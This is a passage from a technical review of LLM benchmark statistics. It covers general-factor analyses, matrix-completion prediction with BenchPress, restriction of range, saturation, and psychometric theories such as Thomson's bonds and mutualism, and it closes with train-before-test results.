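Those peculiarities are visible in the equation's errors. On SWE-bench Verified, models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and models like Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Adjusting a model's ability score can't fix both errors, because a higher ability raises the predicted score on every benchmark. Raising Claude's ability would improve the prediction for SWE-bench Verified but worsen the one for GeoBench.

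Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills. They say that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities and that they chose it for simplicity. Epoch AI now also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. In one of its examples, a model with a general index of 155 has a mathematics index of 160, meaning it does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. The five-point difference is the model's residual in mathematics, in units of general ability.

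### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ask in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* whether any handful of a model's scores can predict the rest. They gathered results from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards up to May 2026. The raw table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of its cells were filled. They kept one setting per model and one version of each benchmark, because near-duplicates would have made the task too easy. Then they dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. This left a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the cells.

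To choose the number of factors, called the rank, they used Soft-Impute. This procedure fills the gaps in the table with initial guesses, finds the closest table that a given number of factors can produce, replaces the guesses with that table's values, and repeats until the values settle. The median percentage error on hidden scores was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks, for both raw scores and logits.

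A model's close relatives in the table might have made its scores easier to predict, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one's scores from the older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Rank 2 was again best for logits, but for raw scores the results for ranks 1 to 3 were too close to pick a best rank.

They support the choice of two factors with principal component analyses of blocks in which every cell is filled.

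| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Two components explain more than 90% in every block, but one component comes close to 90% in most of them, and the blocks with many benchmarks have very few models. These figures support one factor about as well as two. The evidence for two comes from predicting the hidden scores, and that result depends on the method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tried two other factor methods, each of which could select 1, 2, 3 or 5 factors. One most often selected a single factor and the other selected three or five, though both were less accurate than the method the paper adopts.

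Adding a third factor would mean estimating 217 more numbers, one for each model and each benchmark, from the same 2,604 scores. A real ability that affects only a few benchmarks may not improve the predictions enough to make up for the extra estimation error. This table can therefore support only two factors (rank 2), but the models may differ in more than two abilities.

BenchPress, the predictor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos build on this result, first takes logits of the percentage scores and standardises each benchmark. It then predicts a missing score by adding a two-factor correction to the model's average standing, and converts the result back to the original scale. Each model therefore has three fitted numbers, one for its average and two for the correction, so the paper's statement that two numbers largely determine a model's scores describes the Soft-Impute experiment better than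 BenchPress.

In the main test, half of each model's known scores were repeatedly hidden. BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 points for guessing the benchmark's average (on the logit scale). The next table covers only methods that use logits and gives their median errors as percentages of the true score.

| Prediction method | Median percentage error |
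|---|---|
| Benchmark's average | 15.6% |
| Model's average standing | 11.8% |
| One factor | 10.1% |
| Two factors, Soft-Impute | 8.5% |
| BenchPress | 7.8% |

One factor gives about 70% of the improvement from the top row to the bottom. That proportion is rough because the methods differ in more than their number of factors, but most of the predictive power comes from a model's general standing.

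Zeng and Papailiopoulos adapted observational scaling laws to the same matrix and got a median error of 5.9 points at best. These laws need a nearly complete set of standard benchmarks, which this matrix lacks. They note that the laws remain better for predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the matrix. The best completion method also varies between matrices. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to complete matrices without fixing the number of factors. It beat kernel ridge regression, a standard method, on the BenchPress data but lost to it on two other matrices of language model scores.

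GPT-5.5 could also fill in the hidden scores when given the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points with model and benchmark names hidden and 3.5 points with them visible. The names may have helped it reason about each model's strengths or recall published results.

### Five known scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos next searched for a small set of benchmarks that would recover the rest. They started with the single most useful benchmark and kept adding whichever one reduced the error most. The first five were:

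- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields
- Codeforces, a rating for competitive programming
- MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles

With these five, the median error was 3.93 points. A cheaper set reached 4.55.

Both figures are optimistic. The search chose the benchmarks using the same matrix on which it measured the error, and the calculation counts the five known scores as predictions with zero error. A model in the matrix has 31 scores on average, so up to 16% of the errors could be these zeros. At 16%, the reported median is about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that were actually predicted.

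The same counting rule has a larger effect in the test on new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 models released in 2025, using only models with earlier release dates and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But a typical model in this test had 34 scores, so revealing ten makes 29% of the errors zero. The rule has the least effect on the three models with the most scores. With ten known scores, their median errors were 4.2 points for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so four to six points is a more realistic expectation than 2.6.

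Reruns on other data suggest that BenchPress was not tuned to one matrix. An August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks gave a median error of 4.4 points. The error was 2.9 points both on a matrix built from HELM and on one built from Every Eval Ever, a community collection of results. Guessing each benchmark's median score would have given an error of 4.1 points on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever. BenchPress cut that error by 30% on HELM and 59% on Every Eval Ever, so its predictive power can differ greatly between datasets even when its error is the same.

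### What the second factor separates

To interpret the two factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos completed the matrix at rank 2 and ran a principal component analysis on the result. All 133 benchmarks load on the first component with the same sign. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score highest on it, and models with about a billion parameters score lowest. Three-quarters of the completed matrix is predicted, which could make the pattern look tidier than it is. But when they used only the reported scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the first component, so it qualifies as a general factor.

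The second component separates tests of coding and of handling very long texts from competition mathematics and tasks in which an agent searches the web. It does not rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score higher on it than the much stronger GPT-5.5.

Four of the five models at the coding end are Claude models, which resembles Epoch AI's finding that its second component roughly separated Claude from OpenAI's models. The match with Ruan and colleagues is weaker, because their second component put mathematics and coding on the same side, while this one puts competition mathematics opposite coding. Several studies therefore find a second factor, but they do not agree on what it measures.

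Some of the contrast may come from the age of the benchmarks. The mathematics contests at one end date from 2026, and older models are unlikely to have scores on them, so those entries in the completed matrix are probably predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report the check against actual scores only for the first component. They also say the factor could reflect how much each model has practised the kind of task a benchmark uses.

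### Small median errors and large misses

A median error of 4.6 points means half the predictions miss by more than that, and the median is the same whether those larger misses are 6 points or 60. Suppose ten predictions miss by 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 12, 25 and 40 points. The median error is 4.5, but the mean is 10.2.

BenchPress's prediction intervals reflect this long tail. An interval designed to contain the true score 90% of the time is about 27 points wide, and a 95% interval is about 35 points wide. If the errors were normally distributed with the same median, the widths would be about 23 and 27 points. A predicted score of 60 might therefore have a 90% interval of roughly 46 to 74, which could cover both a mediocre model and a very good one.

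Pooling the benchmarks adds to the problem, because a specialised skill affects few of them and the errors it causes are too few to move the median much. This also weakens the evidence against a third factor. Such a factor could cut the error from 30 points to 10 on one score in twenty and add 0.2 points to every other error. The mean error would fall by about 0.8 points, but the median would rise by 0.2 because the improved errors would still be above it. An analyst who chooses the rank by median error would therefore reject the factor.

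Of the 49 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos evaluated individually, 14 had median errors of 15% or more. Predictions were worse for benchmarks with widely spread scores, few results or no other benchmark closely correlated with them. BenchPress's accuracy on a benchmark was not reliably related to how well two factors reproduced that benchmark's scores. This comparison is rough because it filled missing scores with the benchmark's average, but it is a direct example where variance explained did not indicate predictability.

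They also tried to predict each benchmark from the one most correlated with it. For ComplexFuncBench, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, the median error was 11.4 points even though the correlation was 0.85. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, had its strongest correlation with a long-text benchmark, a negative one (−0.79). A safety suite was the hardest benchmark to match, with a best correlation of 0.62.

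These are exceptions, since the median benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with another benchmark. But that figure exaggerates the overlap, because two benchmarks needed only five models in common to be compared. If 100 unrelated benchmarks each shared five models with a given benchmark, the chance that at least one would reach a correlation of 0.97, positive or negative, would be about 46%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of a 0.99 correlation between a test of professional work and a test of web search, calculated from five strong models.

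Some of the remaining error has nothing to do with skill. Rerunning a model on the same questions can change its score by one to three points, and using a different testing program can change it by more than five. In a table that mixes sources, predictions would therefore have some error even if we knew a model's abilities perfectly, so a large miss is not by itself evidence of a skill that the few numbers leave out.

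The order of two models matters more than their exact scores when choosing a grader. BenchPress ordered two models correctly 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points and at least one of the scores being compared was a prediction. Across all pairs with different scores, the figure was 84%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that BenchPress cannot reliably predict a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the table, so it is most likely to misrank specialists.

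## Does the general factor depend on which models are compared?

A principal component analysis summarises the differences among a particular set of models, so its result can change when the models change, even if the benchmarks stay the same. The range of ability among the models matters most. When a sample runs from weak old models to strong new ones, nearly every benchmark ranks the models in roughly the same order, which produces a large first component. The rankings may differ much more from benchmark to benchmark when the models all came out within a few months of each other.

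### Two benchmarks that share only a trend

Suppose two benchmarks have nothing in common except that scores on both rise over time. Each score is the sum of a shared trend, which depends only on the model's release date, and an independent part. In a sample covering several years, let the trend have a variance of 9 and the independent part a variance of 1. Each benchmark then has a total variance of 10, and their covariance is 9, so their correlation r is 0.9. With two benchmarks, the first principal component explains (1 + r)/2 of the variance, which is 95% here.

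If the comparison includes only models from a narrow release window, in which the trend has a variance of 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The first component's share of the variance falls to 60%, close to the 50% minimum for the first of two components.

If models are released evenly over time and the trend is steady, the variance due to the trend grows with the square of the window's length. A drop in that variance from 9 to 0.25 therefore corresponds to a window one-sixth as long.

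| Release window | Trend variance | Correlation | First component, 2 benchmarks | First component, 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 9 | 0.90 | 95% | 91% |
| 3 years | 2.25 | 0.69 | 85% | 72% |
| 2 years | 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 55% |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 0.20 | 60% | 28% |

Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. Choosing models of similar ability removes most of the variance in that ability and leaves the independent parts untouched, so the correlation would fall even if the trend were a real general ability that improved steadily. A high correlation in a wide sample and a low correlation in a narrow one are therefore both weak evidence about whether there is a single ability.

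The effect matters for choosing a grader. In the example, the trend rises by about 1.7 points a year. If the independent parts are normally distributed, a model outscores one two years older on a given benchmark 99% of the time, one a year older 89% of the time, and one a month older 54% of the time. A general score would reliably indicate that a new policy is more capable than a two-year-old grader, but would be little help in comparing two models released within a few months of each other.

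Real benchmarks show the same pattern. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024) reports that two benchmarks often agree closely across a wide range of models but very little on the top few. Epoch AI says that Fiction.liveBench might well rank some models differently from other benchmarks because its results cover only a short period, from December 2024 onwards.

### Holding size or release date fixed

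One remedy is to predict each score from the model's size or release date, subtract the prediction, and analyse what is left. Kearns did this with parameter counts for the 4,395 models on BIG-Bench Hard. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. A few pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated, but a substantial general factor remained.

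Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor a proxy for size. In a plain factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks share. In a model that let size influence the factors, the two largest explained 41% and 36%. But that model also used transformed scores, which were corrected for guessing and stretched near the top of the scale, much as a logit would do. When Kearns used the transformed scores without size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. The transformation therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, so the fall in the average correlation is better evidence about the effect of size.

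Release date is the more practical control for recent commercial models, since developers rarely publish parameter counts. In Krakauer's data, a linear trend in release date accounts for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 72% on GPQA Diamond (graduate science). Subtracting each benchmark's trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks, and from 93% to 81% on four benchmarks with 22 models. Every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively.

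*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied the method to a much newer sample, from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. The main analysis used 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance the factors explain, and release date predicted about half of the variation in models' scores on it (R² = 0.505). Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop, so the data are compatible with no drop.

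The first factor's share of variance is an unstable measure. Keeping one row per model cut Zhu's sample only from 96 rows to 89, but it raised the share from 74.5% to 90.2% and increased the drop after date adjustment to 24.1 points. This is partly because Zhu extracted and rotated three factors, although parallel analysis supported only one, and rotation can move variance between correlated factors. On the 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu attributes the smaller drop to overlap between the two predictors, since later models tend to use more compute. But overlap cannot fully explain it, because adjusting for both removes at least as much variance from every benchmark as adjusting for date alone.

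All these adjustments can also remove too much. Suppose twelve benchmarks depend on one general ability, which accounts for 75% of the variance on each, and release date predicts half of the variation in that ability. The first component then holds 77% of the variance. Subtracting the date trend leaves a shared variance of 0.375 and an independent variance of 0.25, so the correlation between benchmarks falls from 0.75 to 0.60. The first component's share falls by 14 points to 63%, even though the general ability is real. Zhu likewise notes that later models come with better data and methods, so the part of the scores that tracks release date includes real progress. The adjusted figure is best read as the strength of the factor among models of the same age.

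### Krakauer's analysis by period

Another way to limit the trend's effect is to analyse each period separately. Krakauer did this for four periods, with a principal component analysis of the models' scores on GSM8K, MMLU, HumanEval (a programming test) and MATH (competition mathematics problems) in each.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
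| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign of specialisation. Until early 2024, developers mostly trained larger models on more data, and the models improved on everything together. Later, some developers turned to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before answering, and others concentrated on code or tool use. Krakauer cautions that four models are too few to confirm a second factor in the last period, and calls the finding descriptive.

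Comparing only four models can establish very little about the general factor. Even if the benchmarks were unrelated, their scores would correlate by chance, and the squared correlation between two benchmarks would average 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of models, or one-third for four models. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries in the correlation matrix, which would average 4 + 12/3, or 8. The first eigenvalue is at least that sum divided by 4, the number of benchmarks, so it would average at least 2, or 50% of the variance. Chance can also reach the observed value in a larger sample. When Krakauer's simulations shuffled the scores of seven models, the first of four components held 64% or more of the variance about one time in twenty.

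The data are equally compatible with a very strong general factor. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.43 among four models has a 95% interval from −0.91 to 0.98. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares fifteen models. It cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten when measuring agreement between benchmarks, because results from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are chosen. It puts the standard error of a rank correlation near zero at 0.27 for fifteen models, and the same error for four models would be 0.58.

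Krakauer places more weight on the two middle periods, with seven models in each, where the first component's share of variance on five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this drop to real divergence between models, arguing that there is almost no time trend within a six-month period. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six. If releases were evenly spread and the whole correlation came from a steady trend, the shorter period would have 4.7 times less trend variance, and a correlation of 0.90 would fall to 0.66. The observed fall on the four benchmarks, from 0.90 to 0.73, is smaller, so the shorter period could account for it. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, which left the later models less room to differ.

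Sampling error could explain the difference too. After the usual transformation for comparing correlations (Fisher's z), the gap between 0.90 and 0.73 is 0.54, with a standard error of 0.67 for a single pair of benchmarks. Averaging over several pairs reduces that error only slightly, because they all involve the same few models.

Pooling models from different periods hides any decline in the first component. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of the variance on the four benchmarks peaked at 95.5% in early 2024. It fell only to 93.3% by the end because the old, weak models stayed in the sample and kept the range of scores wide. A test for a change point was significant (p = 0.004), but consecutive samples differed by only one model, and Krakauer acknowledges that the test does not separate a gradual trend from a change in structure.

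### Copies of the same model

A public leaderboard may contain many lightly modified versions of one model. For example, it might list 50 variants of model X and 50 of model Y, where Y scores 20 points higher than X on every benchmark and variants of the same model differ by about one point at random. The gap between X and Y contributes a variance of 100 to each benchmark, and the differences between variants contribute 1. Every pair of benchmarks therefore correlates at 100/101, or about 0.99, although the 100 rows provide only one real comparison, between X and Y.

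Copying also makes weak factors look more certain. If every model in a table appears ten times, the correlations stay the same, but 20 models become 200. With ten benchmarks, the formula for the largest eigenvalue likely to arise from noise gives 2.9 for 20 models and 1.5 for 200. A second eigenvalue of 2 would therefore be indistinguishable from noise in the original table but look like a real factor in the copied one. This may affect Kearns's finding of five factors, because the leaderboard listed 4,576 models but only 64 distinct architectures, and Kearns excluded models only if their results were incomplete.

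Ilić and Gignac's comparison of smaller and larger samples suggests that copies did not create their general factor. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compares models' right and wrong answers question by question and keeps 114 models, no two of which have answer patterns that correlate at 0.8 or more. This catches copies with different names, though it may also discard unrelated models that fail on the same questions.

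*CogBattery* (2026) groups its 54 models into 23 families and predicts each family's scores on a task using a first component calculated only from the other families. It gives every family equal weight when measuring errors, so developers with more models don't count more. To calculate intervals for its factors, it redraws whole families instead of single models, so that a large family isn't treated as many independent observations.

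### Saturated benchmarks and chosen benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its maximum. In a sample of models from many years, it still separates old models from new ones and so strengthens the first component. But among the newest models, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. Suppose two benchmarks of 500 questions each measure exactly the same ability, and models score around 95% on both. Chance in the selection of questions gives each score a standard error of about one point. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of one point, about half of the variance on each benchmark is noise, and the two correlate at only 0.51. In a mixed sample where true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, they would correlate at about 0.99.

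*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) measured this loss on five benchmarks for which answers to individual questions were available. Each benchmark was least informative about the models at the top of its range. On one, where the models had similar abilities, raw accuracy had a correlation of 0.21 with estimated capability. The paper also compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the models they shared. The only negative correlation was between GSM8K and a recent benchmark that also tests mathematics. Those two shared eleven models, and the paper does not treat pairs with fewer than twenty as evidence in either direction.

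Saturation also changes which benchmarks people use. They drop tests on which all current models score alike, whether they all pass or all fail, and adopt new ones that separate the models. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this makes any general score partly a product of the benchmark designers' choices. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which reasoning models excel. A general factor calculated from these benchmarks will give those skills more weight, so models that are good at them will seem to have advanced in general ability.

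As evidence, the essay cites the slopes in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measure how sharply a benchmark separates models. They average about 1.5 times higher for benchmarks from 2024 onwards than for earlier ones. The essay calls its case far from conclusive. Better benchmark design could also explain the higher slopes. Ho and colleagues note that the index's method is sensitive to which benchmarks are included, and they test it separately on benchmarks that developers optimise for and on those they don't.

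The choice of tests can strengthen or weaken the first component. If designers keep the tests on which each new generation of models beats the last, those tests share a trend and correlate more strongly. If they choose tests on which the leading models disagree, the results may show differences that the general factor misses. Similarly, the essay suggests that a single factor would summarise the results less well if people took AI benchmarks and models took human intelligence tests, because each set of tests suits the population it was designed for.

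### The factor among recent models

The general factor persists when most of the models in the sample are recent. In Zhu's 96 configurations, the first principal component explained 79.4% of the total variance, a figure that factor rotation does not affect. Parallel analysis found one factor before and after adjustment for release date. In Krakauer's two middle periods, the first component was also well above chance. The first eigenvalues were 4.57 and 3.87, while random shuffling with seven models and five benchmarks gave a value above about 2.9 only one time in twenty.

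A prediction test provides stronger evidence that the factor reflects more than release date. Zhu hid four benchmarks, one at a time, and predicted their scores for models outside the training sample. These four imitate paid professional work or tasks involving tools. Release timing and scale accounted for 46% of the variance in their scores, while the average of the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77%. A model's general performance therefore carries a good deal of information that its age and scale do not. The comparison somewhat favors the average, because the eleven benchmarks included the other three work-related ones, which may share narrower skills with the hidden one.

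Older models' scores also help predict those of newer models, as in the tests by Ruan and colleagues and the BenchPress test on models from 2025. Simply predicting that new models will score higher on everything would achieve some of this success. The BenchPress test partly avoids this problem by using a few of each new model's own scores, but its data are sparse. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) examined a version of the data with 83 models and 49 benchmarks and concluded that too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well.

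Zhu's sample also bears on whether frontier models are becoming more specialised. It dates from almost two years after the start of Krakauer's last period, yet its first component explains a share of the variance much closer to Krakauer's 80% for mid-2024 than to the 64% for the four later models. A collapse of the general factor therefore looks unlikely. A moderate decline is still possible, because the two studies used different benchmarks and Zhu's models vary enough in age for release date to predict half of the variation in the first factor. To detect a decline, researchers would need to give the same unsaturated benchmarks to successive groups of models, with release windows of equal length and many more than seven models in each group.

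## Does one factor mean one underlying ability?

The general factor found among recent models could have several causes. A single ability might drive every score, benchmarks might draw on overlapping sets of small abilities, abilities might strengthen one another as they develop, or developers might work on every skill at once. Any of these would make all the benchmarks correlate with one another. But the effect of training a model on one kind of task depends on which cause is at work, and so does how easily a policy can outperform its grader on that task alone.

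### One cause or many shared elements

Spearman attributed the pattern in human test scores to "mental energy" that powers every kind of thinking. Later psychologists proposed processing speed, working memory or brain size instead. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) review these theories in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* and complain that a century of research has brought no agreement on what *g* is.

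They also distinguish two ways to interpret a factor, as a measure of a common cause or only as a summary of correlated figures. Several mediocre thermometers give correlated readings because the real temperature affects all of them, so a factor calculated from the readings measures something real. An economic index summarises many correlated figures but does not cause any of them.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that correlated test scores do not require a general ability. In his theory, each test draws on many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones. Suppose each test score is the sum of 100 elements, each with a variance of 1, and two tests share 60 of them. Each score then has a variance of 100, and only the shared elements contribute to the covariance, which is 60, so the correlation is 60/√(100 × 100), or 0.6.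 This example contains no general ability, because someone who is strong on one element is no more likely to be strong on another.

A whole set of tests can look like the work of one factor for the same reason. In Thomson's model, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, every bond is equally likely to be sampled. Suppose there are N elements in total and test i uses a random fraction pᵢ of them. Tests i and j then share about pᵢpⱼN elements, and their correlation is about

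pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ.

A one-factor model requires exactly this form, with each correlation equal to the product of the two tests' loadings. A test that uses 64% of the elements has a loading of 0.8, and one that uses 36% has a loading of 0.6. The factor is the sum of all N elements, so it works like the economic index.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to the theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although the theory predicts that they use few elements. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate more closely than obviously related ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards. And brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas the theory predicts general impairment. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence behind these objections is robust.

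Krakauer applies the dispute to language models. The general factor is closer to Spearman's single cause if scores correlate because models share a mechanism, such as the transformer (the network design behind most language models), and closer to a statistical summary if they correlate because models learn from overlapping text or because newer models are better. But a shared design or shared text contributes to the factor only if models vary in how much they gain from it, for example because some are larger or trained for longer. Both explanations then predict that models with more training compute will do better on everything, so they are hard to tell apart.

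### Abilities that strengthen one another

In a third theory, called mutualism, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they develop. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compare this to a lake ecosystem. A survey of lakes might find that those with better water also have more plants and more kinds of fish. This can happen without a single underlying cause comparable to "mental energy", because the parts of an ecosystem support one another. Similarly, better short-term memory helps a child develop better thinking strategies, which in turn make more efficient use of memory.

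They adapt an equation that biologists use for interacting populations. Ability i, at level xᵢ, grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum covers all the other abilities. The first term describes growth that would level off at a limit, Kᵢ, if the ability developed alone, and aᵢ sets its speed. The second term adds the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help from ability j. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, which happens at

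xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Each ability therefore settles at its own limit plus a contribution from each of the others. If a person has two abilities with limits of 12 and 6, and each contributes a third of its level to the other, the abilities settle at 15.75 and 11.25, so the weaker one reaches almost twice its own limit.

Suppose the two limits vary independently between people, with equal variances, and let c be the strength of the help. The final levels are (K₁ + cK₂)/(1 − c²) and (K₂ + cK₁)/(1 − c²), which correlate at 2c/(1 + c²). With c = 1/3, the correlation is 0.6, the same as in Thomson's example. If there are ten abilities and each helps all the others, a c of about 0.08 is enough to give every pair a correlation of 0.6.

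Van der Maas and colleagues point out that when all the interactions are equal, mutualism implies exactly the same covariance matrix as a one-factor model with equal loadings. No amount of test data from fully developed people or models could distinguish the two.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that the general factor in children is already stable at age three, although mutualism implies that it should build up through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan reject his premise. Language models would allow a more direct test because researchers can save copies of a model during training and check whether its abilities become more closely linked.

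### Deep and contingent worlds

All three theories place the cause inside the person or model. In Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness", Burnham adds the possibility that it lies with the developer. He imagines two worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

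Both worlds have precedents in AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained on lightly filtered web text beat specialised systems at many language tasks without being trained for each one.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether or not a single ability underlies them. Suppose a model's score on each test depends on its developer's total budget, which has a variance of 3 across models, plus the share spent on that skill, which varies independently with a variance of 2. The correlation between any two tests is then 3/5, or 0.6 again. The table below compares the four explanations.

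| Explanation | One way to get a correlation of 0.6 | Effect of training on one task |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Each test has a loading of √0.6, or 0.77 | All scores rise if the training improves the underlying ability |
| Overlapping elements | Two tests share 60 of their 100 elements | Scores rise on other tests that use the same elements |
| Mutualism | Each of two abilities contributes a third of its level to the other | Scores rise on tests of the abilities it supports |
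| Separate investment | Budgets have a variance of 3 and spending on single skills a variance of 2 | Only that task's score rises |

The last column matters most for graders. If separate investment explains the general factor, a developer could train a policy to outmatch its grader at one task while the two models' general scores stayed close. If one underlying ability explains it, the same gain would appear across the benchmarks.

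Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because of the second component that separates Claude from OpenAI's models. He finds it more telling that developers spend heavily on specialised training tasks for particular industries, which they would have little need to do if skills transferred freely. But he acknowledges that they might do so even if training on one task also improved others. He suggests testing this by creating a benchmark for something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't know what data the models were trained on. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the results.

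Some researchers doubt that benchmark scores measure a general ability. Krakauer cites François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data. Ilić and Gignac decided against calling their general factor "artificial general intelligence" because true general intelligence should also appear on spatial tests, which they had not included. They preferred the word "achievement", which describes what a model has learned but not how good it could become with more practice.

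### Giving every model the same preparation

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that models differ in how much task-relevant data developers include in their training. Including such data is not cheating, because it does not contain the test questions, but it may make one model family look better than another that was simply trained on less of it. The paper proposes training every model on the same material before testing it, which would reduce this advantage.

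*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

Zhang and colleagues tested each model on every benchmark twice, once as released and once after fine-tuning it (training it a little further) on up to 50,000 practice examples from that benchmark. They went through the examples five times at each of three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They started from the released model for each benchmark, which produced 61 × 24, or 1,464, fine-tuned models.

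They measured agreement between benchmarks by Kendall's tau, which is the proportion of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the proportion they rank in opposite orders. It equals 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The mean rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks on average ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

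The first principal component's share of the variance also rose, from 70% to 86%, while the second's fell from 13% to 7%. The change was larger within most families.

| Family | Models | Mean tau, as released | Mean tau, fine-tuned | First component, as released | First component, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 70% | 86% |
| Qwen | 26 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 74% | 93% |
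| Llama | 8 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 69% | 90% |
| Gemma | 8 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 58% | 92% |
| Pythia | 8 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 61% | 89% |
| Yi | 7 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 48% | 67% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's potential, or how well it could do after preparation, depends mostly on a single factor. They suggest that the weaker components in ordinary benchmark scores may reflect how much each model has already trained on similar tasks. If so, much of the residual variance comes from preparation. That variance would still count as residual skill, because a well-prepared model would keep its advantage on fresh questions of the same kind. However, other models could catch up with modest practice.

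Two checks support this. Lighter preparation, which only adds five solved examples to the prompt, raised the mean tau to 0.61, between the other two results. Chance differences in scores explain only part of the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, preparation still raised agreement from 0.58 to 0.77.

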